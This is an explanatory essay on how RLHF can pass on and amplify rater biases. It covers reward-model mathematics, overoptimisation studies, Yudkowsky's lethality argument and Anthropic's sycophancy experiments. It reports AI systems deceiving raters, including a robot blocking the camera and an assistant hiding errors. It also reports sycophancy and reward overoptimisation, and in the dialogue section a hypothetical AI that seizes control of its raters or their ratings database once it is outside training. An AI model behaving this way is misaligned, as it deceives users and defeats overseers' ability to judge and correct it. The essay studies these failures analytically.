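# Whether training AI on human ratings amplifies human bias, and the problem of human non-alignment

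## How human ratings become a training signal, and where error can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's opinions of their answers. People compare answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use RLHF when they have no rule for telling a good answer from a bad one. For example, a program can check a sum or run code, but it can't judge which of two explanations is clearer.

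The people who compare answers are called raters, whether a company hires them or they are ordinary users clicking a thumbs-up. Some of their mistakes are slips, but others are biases that many raters share, since people tend to favour answers that agree with them, sound sure or look thorough. An assistant trained to win their approval may pick up these biases, and may end up more biased than the raters. Whether it does depends on how developers process the ratings and train the assistant on them.

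### From a click to a score

Christiano and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots, and programs that played Atari games without seeing the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each clip a second or two long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no ready-made score. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

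The InstructGPT recipe is still the easiest to follow. OpenAI hired 40 contractors after a screening test and fine-tuned its GPT-3 language model on sample answers they wrote. This produced the base policy, which is the language model before it is optimised against a reward model. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring all the answers and no human raters involved.

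In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that a ranking only identifies the best of the answers shown, which may all be wrong. Labs now also get some comparisons from AI models instead of people, and outsiders don't know what proportion.

To get from comparisons to scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

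$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 0.405 predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 60% of comparisons, because $e^{0.405}$ is about 1.5, or odds of three to two. A gap of 2.2 predicts 90%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings estimates how often one will beat the other.

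Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The scores are the numbers that best account for the raters' choices, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true.

The assistant then trains against those scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the base policy. In Ziegler and colleagues' version, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ earns

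$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\rho$ is the base policy and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. Suppose the assistant has become ten times as likely as the base policy to give some answer. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points, and the habit pays only if the reward model scores it at least that much above the alternatives. The penalty keeps the text coherent. It also keeps the assistant close to the kind of answer on which the reward model had some evidence.

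Lowering $\beta$ raises the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes towards high scores. Best-of-N is a cruder way to apply pressure without further training. It draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N applies more pressure.

### Noise and systematic error

Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random in one comparison out of ten. Under this assumption, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring option never exceeds 95%, however large the score gap. This is a sensible way to handle occasional slips, but it also assumes that the errors don't systematically favor one kind of option over another.

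Suppose two answers are equally good, so ideal raters would split evenly, but actual raters pick one of them 53% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more confident. In a sample of 100 comparisons, chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points either way, which is enough to hide the raters' bias. In a sample of 10,000, chance moves it by only about half a point, so the bias is clear, and a reward model fitted to the larger sample will learn it more accurately. Collecting more ratings therefore averages out random noise but makes systematic error, which goes the same way each time, easier to learn.

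The shift from 50% to 53% comes from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, in which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that tired or distressed raters may come to prefer a certain kind of answer. In their worked example, a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose that kind. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the resulting three-point shift into a score gap of about 0.12. That gap is small for one pair, but if it recurs across a whole class of prompts, that kind of answer consistently gets a higher score.

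The paper also calculates what happens when raters share an employer and a schedule, so that their judgements are correlated. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes noise average out more slowly but does not change the three-point lean. All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and the paper presents its claim about strain as a hypothesis.

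Some systematic errors are harmless when raters' judgements are used to compare answers. If a rater is generous to every answer, the generosity cancels out. The comparison is distorted when a rater favours some feature, such as length or agreement, that one answer has more of than the other. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) describes models that learn to predict a human rating by combining several judges' scores, and reports the effect of deliberately corrupting the human ratings. With random noise in 30% of the ratings, the models still accounted for more than half of the variation. Systematic distortion did more harm, as one would expect, and at 50% contamination the figure fell below 40%. But the two figures are for different levels of contamination, and one of the systematic distortions was a uniform shift up or down, which would cancel out in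 a comparison.

Agreement among raters doesn't show which kind of error is present. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on one of the summarising tasks. Some of that disagreement must be noise, since many of the texts were nearly as good as each other. But higher agreement would not have proved the labels accurate, because raters who all rely on the same shortcut also agree closely.

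### Three gaps

Error can enter at three points: between the truth and the rater, between the rater and the reward model, and between the reward model and the trained assistant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the method's known problems in nearly the same way, into problems with the feedback, the reward model and the policy. The division is useful because fixing a problem at one point often doesn't fix problems at the others.

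Ratings can be wrong because raters can't see what actually happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, gives a well-known example. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. It learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The viewers reported what they saw, and the training worked as designed on those reports. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, without changing the learning algorithm.

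More ratings would not have helped. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and illustrate it with an assistant that installs software. The installation fails, and the assistant can either leave the error message on the screen or send it somewhere the user won't look. If users take a screen without errors as a good sign, they will prefer the run that hid the error. The proof assumes that raters are sensible given what they believe and that the supply of comparisons is unlimited. Even then, training favours whatever makes the work look best to the rater. Actual raters are less consistent than the ones in the proof and are unlikely to do better.

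Raters can also judge by a shortcut even when they can see everything. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise articles, and the models became what they call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source. The labellers preferred these summaries even to reference summaries written by people. Some labellers may have checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying may also have been a safe way to be accurate, since the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The result led the researchers to warn that testing a model on the raters who trained it shows only that it fits those raters. The test will miss a blind spot that the raters share with the people evaluating the model.

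A reward model can diverge from the rater's judgment even when every rating is right. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, the reward model then captured only part of the true goal. It had learned that losing a point is bad but had not properly learned that winning one is good, and the trained player sometimes repeated the same volley endlessly. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) attribute the failure to the reward model overestimating the reward in situations where it had received no feedback.

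A reward model for language also has to compress many factors into a single number. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies his textbook, lists some of them: honesty, helpfulness, tone, format and length, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. A reward model can predict choices quite well while giving these factors the wrong weights.

Pong also illustrates the gap between reward model and trained assistant. A mistaken score for endless volleys does no harm as long as nobody plays them. Optimisation makes the mistake matter because it favours whatever scores well, including overrated answers. As the assistant changes, it also produces answers unlike those the raters compared, and the scores for these are less reliable. Collecting fresh ratings during training helps. When Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the current model's summaries,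 labellers on one of the two datasets preferred the resulting model's summaries 71% of the time to those of a model trained only on the original batch. The drift penalty also helps, by limiting how far the assistant can change. How well either protects against the raters' own errors is a separate question, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, holds that such errors are fatal once optimisation is strong enough.

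### What "human non-alignment" means

Human non-alignment means that people's judgements depart from the truth, from their own considered interests and from one another. People are therefore not the fixed standard that discussions of AI alignment tend to assume, and an AI trained to match their judgements inherits these departures.

A rating is most plainly wrong when it departs from the truth. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people looking for critical errors in machine-written summaries missed more than half of them, even with no time limit. Whether a summary contains such an error is a matter of fact, so in principle someone could check the rater's answer.

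It is harder to tell when a rating departs from the rater's own considered interests. Someone who shows an assistant a business plan may rate praise above criticism, and a year later, with the savings gone, wish they had done the opposite. They honestly reported what they preferred when asked (their stated preference), but this differed from what they would want with full information and time to reflect (their considered preference). Economists have worried about this for decades. Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choosing a thing is not the same as preferring it, and Albert Hirschman's observation that people have preferences about their own preferences. RLHF records the choice, but the rater's considered preference is not available to check it against, at least at the time.

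People can disagree without anyone being mistaken, as when one reader wants a blunt answer and another wants a gentle one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with human values more broadly. According to Casper and colleagues, roughly half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. A different group might well have produced a different assistant. There is also no neutral way to combine everyone's preferences, since the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic conditions of fairness. A standard reward model still produces a single score, so it may average away a minority's settled opinion as noise.

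### Inheriting a bias and amplifying it

An assistant inherits a bias if it shows the bias because its raters do. It amplifies the bias if it shows it more than some baseline, so a claim of amplification means little without a stated baseline.

One possible baseline for judging amplification is the base policy, which is the model before it is trained on human ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this baseline in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgement, and they measure it by how often a model endorses a false belief that the user's message reveals. If this rate is higher after training than before, training has amplified sycophancy. They also derive the condition under which this happens. They write that optimisation pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", so they look for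 the source in the reward that the model learned from raters.

The other possible baseline is how often the raters themselves pick a biased answer over a sound one. An assistant can amplify bias relative to one baseline but not the other. Suppose the base policy endorses a user's false claim in 30% of its answers, and raters choosing between an endorsement and a correction pick the endorsement 53% of the time. An assistant that endorses the claim in 45% of its answers after training has amplified the bias of the base policy but not that of the raters. If it endorses the claim in 80% of its answers, it has amplified both.

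A slight preference among raters can become a consistent one in the assistant. The reward model turns the raters' 53–47 split into a score gap, and during optimisation the assistant receives the higher score each time it gives the favoured answer. If those two answers were the only ones available and there were no penalty for drift, its best strategy would be to give the favoured answer every time.

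Training on ratings can also reduce a fault. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The ratings do not account for all of the improvement, because InstructGPT had also learned from the contractors' written examples.

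## Yudkowsky's argument that learning from ratings means learning human error

If raters pick a biased answer 53% of the time, an assistant trained on their ratings may be somewhat worse than it should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that with a powerful enough AI, the result is fatal. His essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), hosted on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Item 20 is about human ratings.

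### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky wrote item 20 as one dense paragraph. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Human raters make systematic errors, regular enough that someone could describe them briefly and predict them.
2. The best predictor of human ratings therefore predicts the errors too.
3. Such a predictor gives a high score to any answer that raters would wrongly rate highly.
4. An AI that maximises predicted ratings looks for the highest scores it can find, so it seeks out cases where people err.
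5. For a sufficiently capable AI, the highest-scoring options are fatal to the raters.

The conclusion is that an AI which learned human ratings perfectly, and maximised them perfectly, would kill the people who gave them.

Better engineering doesn't obviously help, because a more accurate model of the ratings is also a more accurate model of the mistakes. To get from rating errors to human deaths, Yudkowsky relies on the neighbouring items 18 and 19 in his list. He argues that an AI can get a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give it, so a high reward doesn't show that the AI did what they wanted. He writes that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't demanding perfection.

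Experiments can test much of this argument. Researchers can find out whether raters err in regular ways by having them rate answers whose truth is already known. Step 2 is close to true by definition for the best possible predictor, but researchers need to measure whether the reward models that labs build pick up rater errors. Step 3 follows from step 2. Researchers can test a mild form of step 4 by checking whether an assistant has moved towards the answers that raters get wrong. Nobody can safely test step 5, which concerns AIs able to overpower people.

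Some evidence on step 2 comes from outside RLHF. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick and colleagues (2017) found that image classifiers still did well with twenty random labels for every correct one. When the researchers instead skewed the errors towards one wrong label until it was as common as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on the answers of weaker ones. Larger strong models copied fewer of the weaker models' mistakes, which is encouraging. But the strong models copied many of the mistakes when they were easy to predict, and Yudkowsky's first premise is that human mistakes are predictable.

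### When a slightly wrong reward model is harmless

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Tyre and Wentworth (2023) argue about item 20 of Yudkowsky's list. Eli Tyre had been rereading the list and couldn't see why this item was lethal. He reasons that the reward model will be wrong in some places and that people will lose some value there, but he asks why it has to be exact to avoid killing everyone.

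John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answers that it doesn't. He argues that an approximation is fine as long as it is approximately right everywhere, but he thinks ratings are wildly off in many situations. He dislikes the word "bias" here because it suggests data that are only a little off. His example is a visit to a theme park, where queueing took up 95% of his time but makes up about 30% of what he remembers, so a rating made from memory would give the queueing too little weight.

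The harmless case has a simple mathematical form, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out. Suppose the score $s$ of an answer is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with that score is

$$E[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

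If the errors have a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of each extra point of score reflects true quality and 20% is luck. Under these assumptions, selecting more strongly for high scores never makes the answers worse, so Tyre's intuition is right for this kind of error.

Selecting for high scores fails when errors grow faster than quality at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned from ordinary answers that longer is better. The rule works for those answers, but an assistant optimised against it soon writes answers longer than any the raters compared, where extra length adds nothing. A commenter under the dialogue reports a more precise condition, based on theorems proved with Drake Thomas. If errors are independent of quality, even unlimited selection for a high score can yield unlimited true value, provided that extreme quality is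 more common than extreme error. Another commenter objects to assuming independence, since an error produced by aiming at the wrong thing will depend on what one was aiming at. That objection seems right for rater bias, because a preference for agreement rewards a feature of the answer, and an assistant can supply as much of that feature as the raters will reward.

Tyre offers a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted to lighter books. He sees this as a crude measure failing in a familiar situation. But page counts presumably tracked learning well enough for the books he would have read anyway. They stopped tracking it once he began choosing books to raise his page count, which is rather close to Wentworth's point.

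### Learning the raters instead of the goal

Tyre then imagines people giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, along with near misses such as going camping and hating it. The AI's concept of happiness wouldn't match his exactly, but his own is fuzzy anyway, and the examples only need to rule out the errors he would mind. He wouldn't mind if the AI's concept included people emulated on computers, but he would be horrified if it included bodies that acted happy with nobody conscious inside.

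Wentworth thinks an AI would probably form something like the human concept of happiness, even without labelled examples, and that an AI that truly aimed at that concept might turn out all right. But he doubts whether training on ratings would give it that aim. The rewards depend on the ratings, so wherever ratings and happiness differ, an AI that pursues high ratings gets more reward than one that pursues happiness. Training therefore favours an AI that targets the rating process itself.

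What such an AI does once it has real power depends on exactly how it understands that process. If it thinks of a person looking at snapshots of the world, it stages the scenes in the snapshots and does whatever it wants with everything else. If it thinks of the particular raters in their building, it might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. If it thinks of the database where the ratings are stored, it fills the database with thumbs-ups and may not interfere with people for a while.

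Tyre objects that raters would punish all of this. If training included a simulated version of the mechanical suits, using them would earn a terrible score. Wentworth replies that an AI with a good model of its training would know that the real raters were outside the simulation. It would not trap simulated raters, because the real ones would give it a bad score. Once out of the simulation, it could reach the real raters, and the same goal would lead it to use the suits. The AI need not have been biding its time during training, since its goal would not have changed.

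The rest of the disagreement is about how far an AI generalises from its training. An AI that has learned not to stab people with pine-handled knives must also learn not to stab them with birch-handled ones, so Tyre hopes it will generalise to something like respect for people's bodies. But if it generalises all the way to "do what the raters reward", that protection disappears. He suggests that the simpler rule about respecting bodies might take hold early in training, before the AI can model its raters in any detail, and then persist. Wentworth expects a general intelligence to rely mostly on explicit models and planning, and less on leftover habits. Tyre replies that GPT-4, then the leading model, seemed quite general but looked to him more like a collection of overlapping habits. He ends by accepting the argument as a good guess about superintelligence, though he expects the field to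 surprise him.

I would put less weight on the mechanical suits than on the incentive behind them.

 

An assistant can become sycophantic without modelling its raters, because training may have made agreeable phrasing more likely. Evidence of sycophancy therefore supports a mild form of the first four steps of item 20, but it doesn't show whether the AI has made the rating process its goal. As Wentworth notes, item 20 describes what happens if an AI optimises hard for ratings, while Yudkowsky expects training to produce an AI with some stranger aim.

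### Correcting for predictable errors

If rater errors are as regular as Yudkowsky says, developers should be able to model and subtract them. Experts could check a sample of answers at length, and a second model could learn to predict how the ordinary ratings differ from the experts' verdicts. Developers could then use those predictions to adjust every score.

This is a good reply wherever experts can establish the truth. If raters overrate long answers by a known amount, a developer can subtract that amount from their ratings. But a correction learned from answers that experts can check has to work on answers they can't. Training also optimises the assistant for the corrected score, which pushes it towards any errors the correction missed.

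Without the expert sample, we can't tell from the ratings which part of them is error. If raters favour confident answers, the data look the same whether confidence fools them or confident answers are better. Proofs about recovering preferences from flawed choices confirm that the preferences recovered depend on what one assumes about the flaws.

Tyre asks Wentworth whether omniscient raters would solve the problem. Wentworth says roughly yes, because ratings would no longer diverge from real wishes in training. An AI might still end up wanting the ratings for their own sake, since training would not distinguish the two goals, but training would no longer favour that outcome. Tyre then proposes a weaker condition, that raters have a way to learn everything the AI knows, and Wentworth answers "maybe".

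### Judging is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2022, was more hopeful about human judgement. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, most people can tell which of two phones is better, even though very few could build one. If the same holds for the work of AI systems, people can supervise systems that outperform them, especially if other AIs help find flaws.

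Yudkowsky's evidence from science is an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where two committees judged the same papers. Although reviewing a paper takes about twelve hours and writing one takes perhaps a thousand, the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But they would have agreed on about 62% if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement between committees, like agreement among raters, also doesn't prove that they were right.

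Leike also aims for less than Yudkowsky demands. He wants an AI good enough to help with alignment research, with people checking its work, and he expects any measure of quality to need replacing after a while. He lists exceptions to his principle. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test what is in the bottle, and the market is full of poor products. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than honest work. An attacker who controls the randomness in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss the backdoor in the code.

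Critics challenge that last exception most strongly, because raters reward what convinces them. Suppose that of all possible ten-page research proposals, a reviewer would find $2^{200}$ convincing, and only $2^{100}$ of those are correct. A process that selected purely for convincing the reviewer would almost never produce a correct one. The same arithmetic would apply to human authors if they aimed only to convince, but most are also trying to be right, which is largely why their convincing papers aren't almost all wrong. Ratings reward an assistant only for convincing the rater, so anything else that steers it towards the truth has to come from another source, such as the honest writing from which the base policy learned.

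Conditions of work matter too. A reviewer with a month will reject many proposals that would get past a reviewer with five minutes.

Leike's principle and item 20 can both be true. A teacher may be far better at marking essays than at writing them and still give long essays too many marks. Item 20 depends only on the teacher's bias toward long essays. Leike writes of OpenAI's training measure that "at some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators". In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he says that paying people for answers works while the tasks are fairly easy but will eventually stop working, so he wants AI to help with the judging.

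### Staying close to the base policy

The penalty for drifting from the base policy is another defence, because an assistant that stays close to that policy can't reach the extreme cases in which ratings go badly wrong. How well this works depends on how common the bad behaviour already was in the base policy.

With the penalty in place, the assistant that scores best gives each answer with probability

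$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is again the base policy and $\beta$ the cost of drift. Take the score gap of 0.12 that corresponds to a 53–47 split among raters, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. The odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. If the base policy endorsed a user's false claim in 30% of its answers, the trained assistant endorses it in 59%. Halving $\beta$ takes that to 83%.

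Now suppose the base policy tries to bribe the rater in one answer out of a million. With the same score gap and $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained assistant does so about three times in a million. For it to try bribery half the time, the bribe would have to score 1.38 points higher than the alternative, which means raters would prefer the bribe about 80% of the time. The penalty therefore protects strongly against behaviour that is rare in human writing, but much less against flattery, which is common. It makes the dramatic endings in the dialogue less likely to result from a chatbot's ordinary training, but still allows a good deal of everyday bias.

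### Rated quality rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarising models with weaker and weaker versions of the penalty. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but human raters' preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which the reward model overrated.

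Mapping such curves in detail takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They had this reference model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the reference model scored the results.

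They measured distance from the base policy as $d = \sqrt{KL}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-N, the reference score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast real quality rises at first, and this $\beta$ (unrelated to the drift penalty) is how fast the gains erode. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose the formula using N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

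Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't exploit the reward model any more than a smaller one. This is mildly reassuring about more capable AI, although the team tested only two sizes. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, which none of theirs were.

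They found that the drift penalty didn't improve the reference score at any given distance from the base policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early is useful if someone knows when the reference score peaks, and finding that point requires a judge more reliable than the reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Using a reference scorer with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600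 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Their theory implies that the permitted divergence from the base policy should grow no faster than $\log M$.

The trend also held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the labels, though this is weak evidence about what happens when raters share a bias.

All of these curves concern the gap between the reward model and whoever supplies its labels. Stiennon and colleagues used human raters as the final judges, so a mistake shared by those raters would have counted as quality. In the experiments with a reference scorer, the scorer is right by definition. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it doesn't cover a second problem, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend.

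The difference matters because the two problems need different remedies. A larger reward model trained on more data follows its labels more closely, and in these experiments that delays the fall. If the reward model matched the reference scorer perfectly, there would be no fall. Yudkowsky's argument starts with a reward model that has already learned its raters perfectly, and the danger he describes comes from the raters' own mistakes. To detect it, an experiment has to score the answers against something other than the raters' opinion.

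## Anthropic's study of rated answers, and whether the bias comes from ratings or from pretraining

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They mostly used questions with known answers, so they could see when an assistant, a reward model or a rater chose agreement over the truth. A lot of later work builds on the paper, including a theorem that Shapira and colleagues proved in 2026.

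The study began with five assistants, all trained partly on human feedback: Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 chat model.

In one test, the researchers asked AI assistants to comment on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. They then repeated the request, adding that the user liked the text or had written it, or that the user disliked it or hadn't written it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The assistants commented more positively on the same text when the user liked it, and more negatively when the user disliked it. For example, Claude 2 commented on a correct explanation of why the sun looks white from space. It called the explanation a strong scientific argument when the user liked it, but objected to a "flawed premise" and made physics errors when the user disliked it.

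In another test, the assistant answered a factual or mathematical question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 admitted a mistake on 98% of questions and changed its answer on 86%. GPT-4 did both least often, at 42% and 32%. Changes from right to wrong were more common than changes from wrong to right, and assistants changed answers even when they had stated more than 95% confidence in them.

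The researchers also had users suggest a wrong answer while saying they were "really not sure" about it. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and Llama 2 was affected most. Finally, they gave the assistants famous poems under the wrong poet's name. The assistants often repeated the error, though they could name the right poet when asked.

These tests show that the assistants were sycophantic but not why, since each had gone through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and training on feedback. Sharma and colleagues turned to the ratings to look for the cause.

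### What the ratings rewarded

Anthropic had earlier published a large set of human comparisons between assistants' answers. The team took 15,000 pairs from the part about helpfulness and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature counted with raters:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

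Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much the feature matters. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the score gap split into named features. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same ratings, correctly predicted about 72%.

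With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by at most about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone had a stronger effect in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers.

Optimisation could greatly amplify this small bias. A 56–44 split would raise the share of answers that endorse a false claim from 30% to 83% under the earlier formula for the best-scoring assistant, with $\beta$ at 0.1. But that calculation leaves out truthfulness. If raters reward a correction for being true about as much as they reward an endorsement for agreeing, the two effects roughly cancel and sycophancy may not grow at all.

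The feature is also broader than sycophancy because it covers the user's preferences as well as their beliefs. Someone who asks for vegetarian recipes is right to prefer an answer without meat. Part of the six points is probably good service, which the regression can't separate from the rest.

### Convincing wrong answers

To test raters directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "vaccines are dangerous" to "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, based on how probable Claude 2 rated each one. A model instructed to deceive wrote persuasive paragraphs supporting each misconception, and the researchers kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The same model, with different instructions, wrote paragraphs explaining why each misconception was wrong.

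Five crowdworkers then compared each pair of paragraphs without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowdworkers weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so the wrong answers didn't flatter them by agreeing with them. The experiment measures how often a persuasive falsehood fools a rater. A rater who already held the belief might well prefer the falsehood more often.

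The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it gave the sycophantic paragraph a higher score than the reasoned refutation 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it gave the sycophantic paragraph a higher score than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time.

The 95% figure is less worrying than it looks, because a one-line denial is a poor answer and a sensible rater might mark it down. The 45% figure is more worrying, but it applies only to the hardest misconceptions. Claude 2 gave about three-quarters of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true. Human raters are also not solely responsible for this reward model's preferences, since Anthropic trained it on both human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

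### Mixed results under optimisation

Optimising against the reward model did not consistently make assistants more sycophantic, even though the reward model sometimes favours sycophancy.

The team first used best-of-N sampling: they generated up to 32 answers per prompt with a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then used Claude 2's reward model to choose one. As the number of answers grew, the chosen feedback became more flattering, but the chosen answers less often agreed with users' wrong suggestions or repeated their wrong attributions of poems.

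They then repeated the selection, but before the reward model scored an answer, they added an opening exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant promised to give it. The reward model then consistently picked less sycophantic answers, so the ordinary version had been passing over more truthful ones.

The results from reinforcement learning were also mixed. Flattering feedback and wrong attributions both increased during Claude 2's training. In an older assistant with 52 billion parameters, flattering feedback and agreement with wrong suggestions increased, but wrong attributions showed no clear trend.

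Only flattering feedback rose in all three experiments. This may be because the reward model favors both truth and agreement, which conflict when a user has a fact wrong. Warm comments on a weak argument aren't plainly false, so the preference for truth counts against them less.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues attribute sycophancy to several causes, probably including pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They also point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

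### Sycophancy in models that nobody had rated

An earlier Anthropic study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), had already given a reason to doubt that ratings were the main cause. The researchers showed models a short biography of a user who had an opinion about some claim, then had the models choose whether they agreed with the claim. In one example, the user is Alice, a language researcher who rejects the claim that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track.

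The researchers compared models of several sizes after different amounts of RLHF, including none. Larger models sided with the user much more often, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. They suggested that base models had learned this from internet text, where people on sites such as Reddit often talk to others who share their views.

This comparison is a good way to separate the effect of ratings from that of pretraining, because it holds pretraining fixed and varies the RLHF. But it covers only opinions, stated in one kind of prompt.

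The LessWrong post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (nostalgebraist, 2023) called the result startling. A base model predicts how a text will continue, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the "Assistant" in this dialogue is a flatterer, so it was odd that a base model would predict agreement so confidently.

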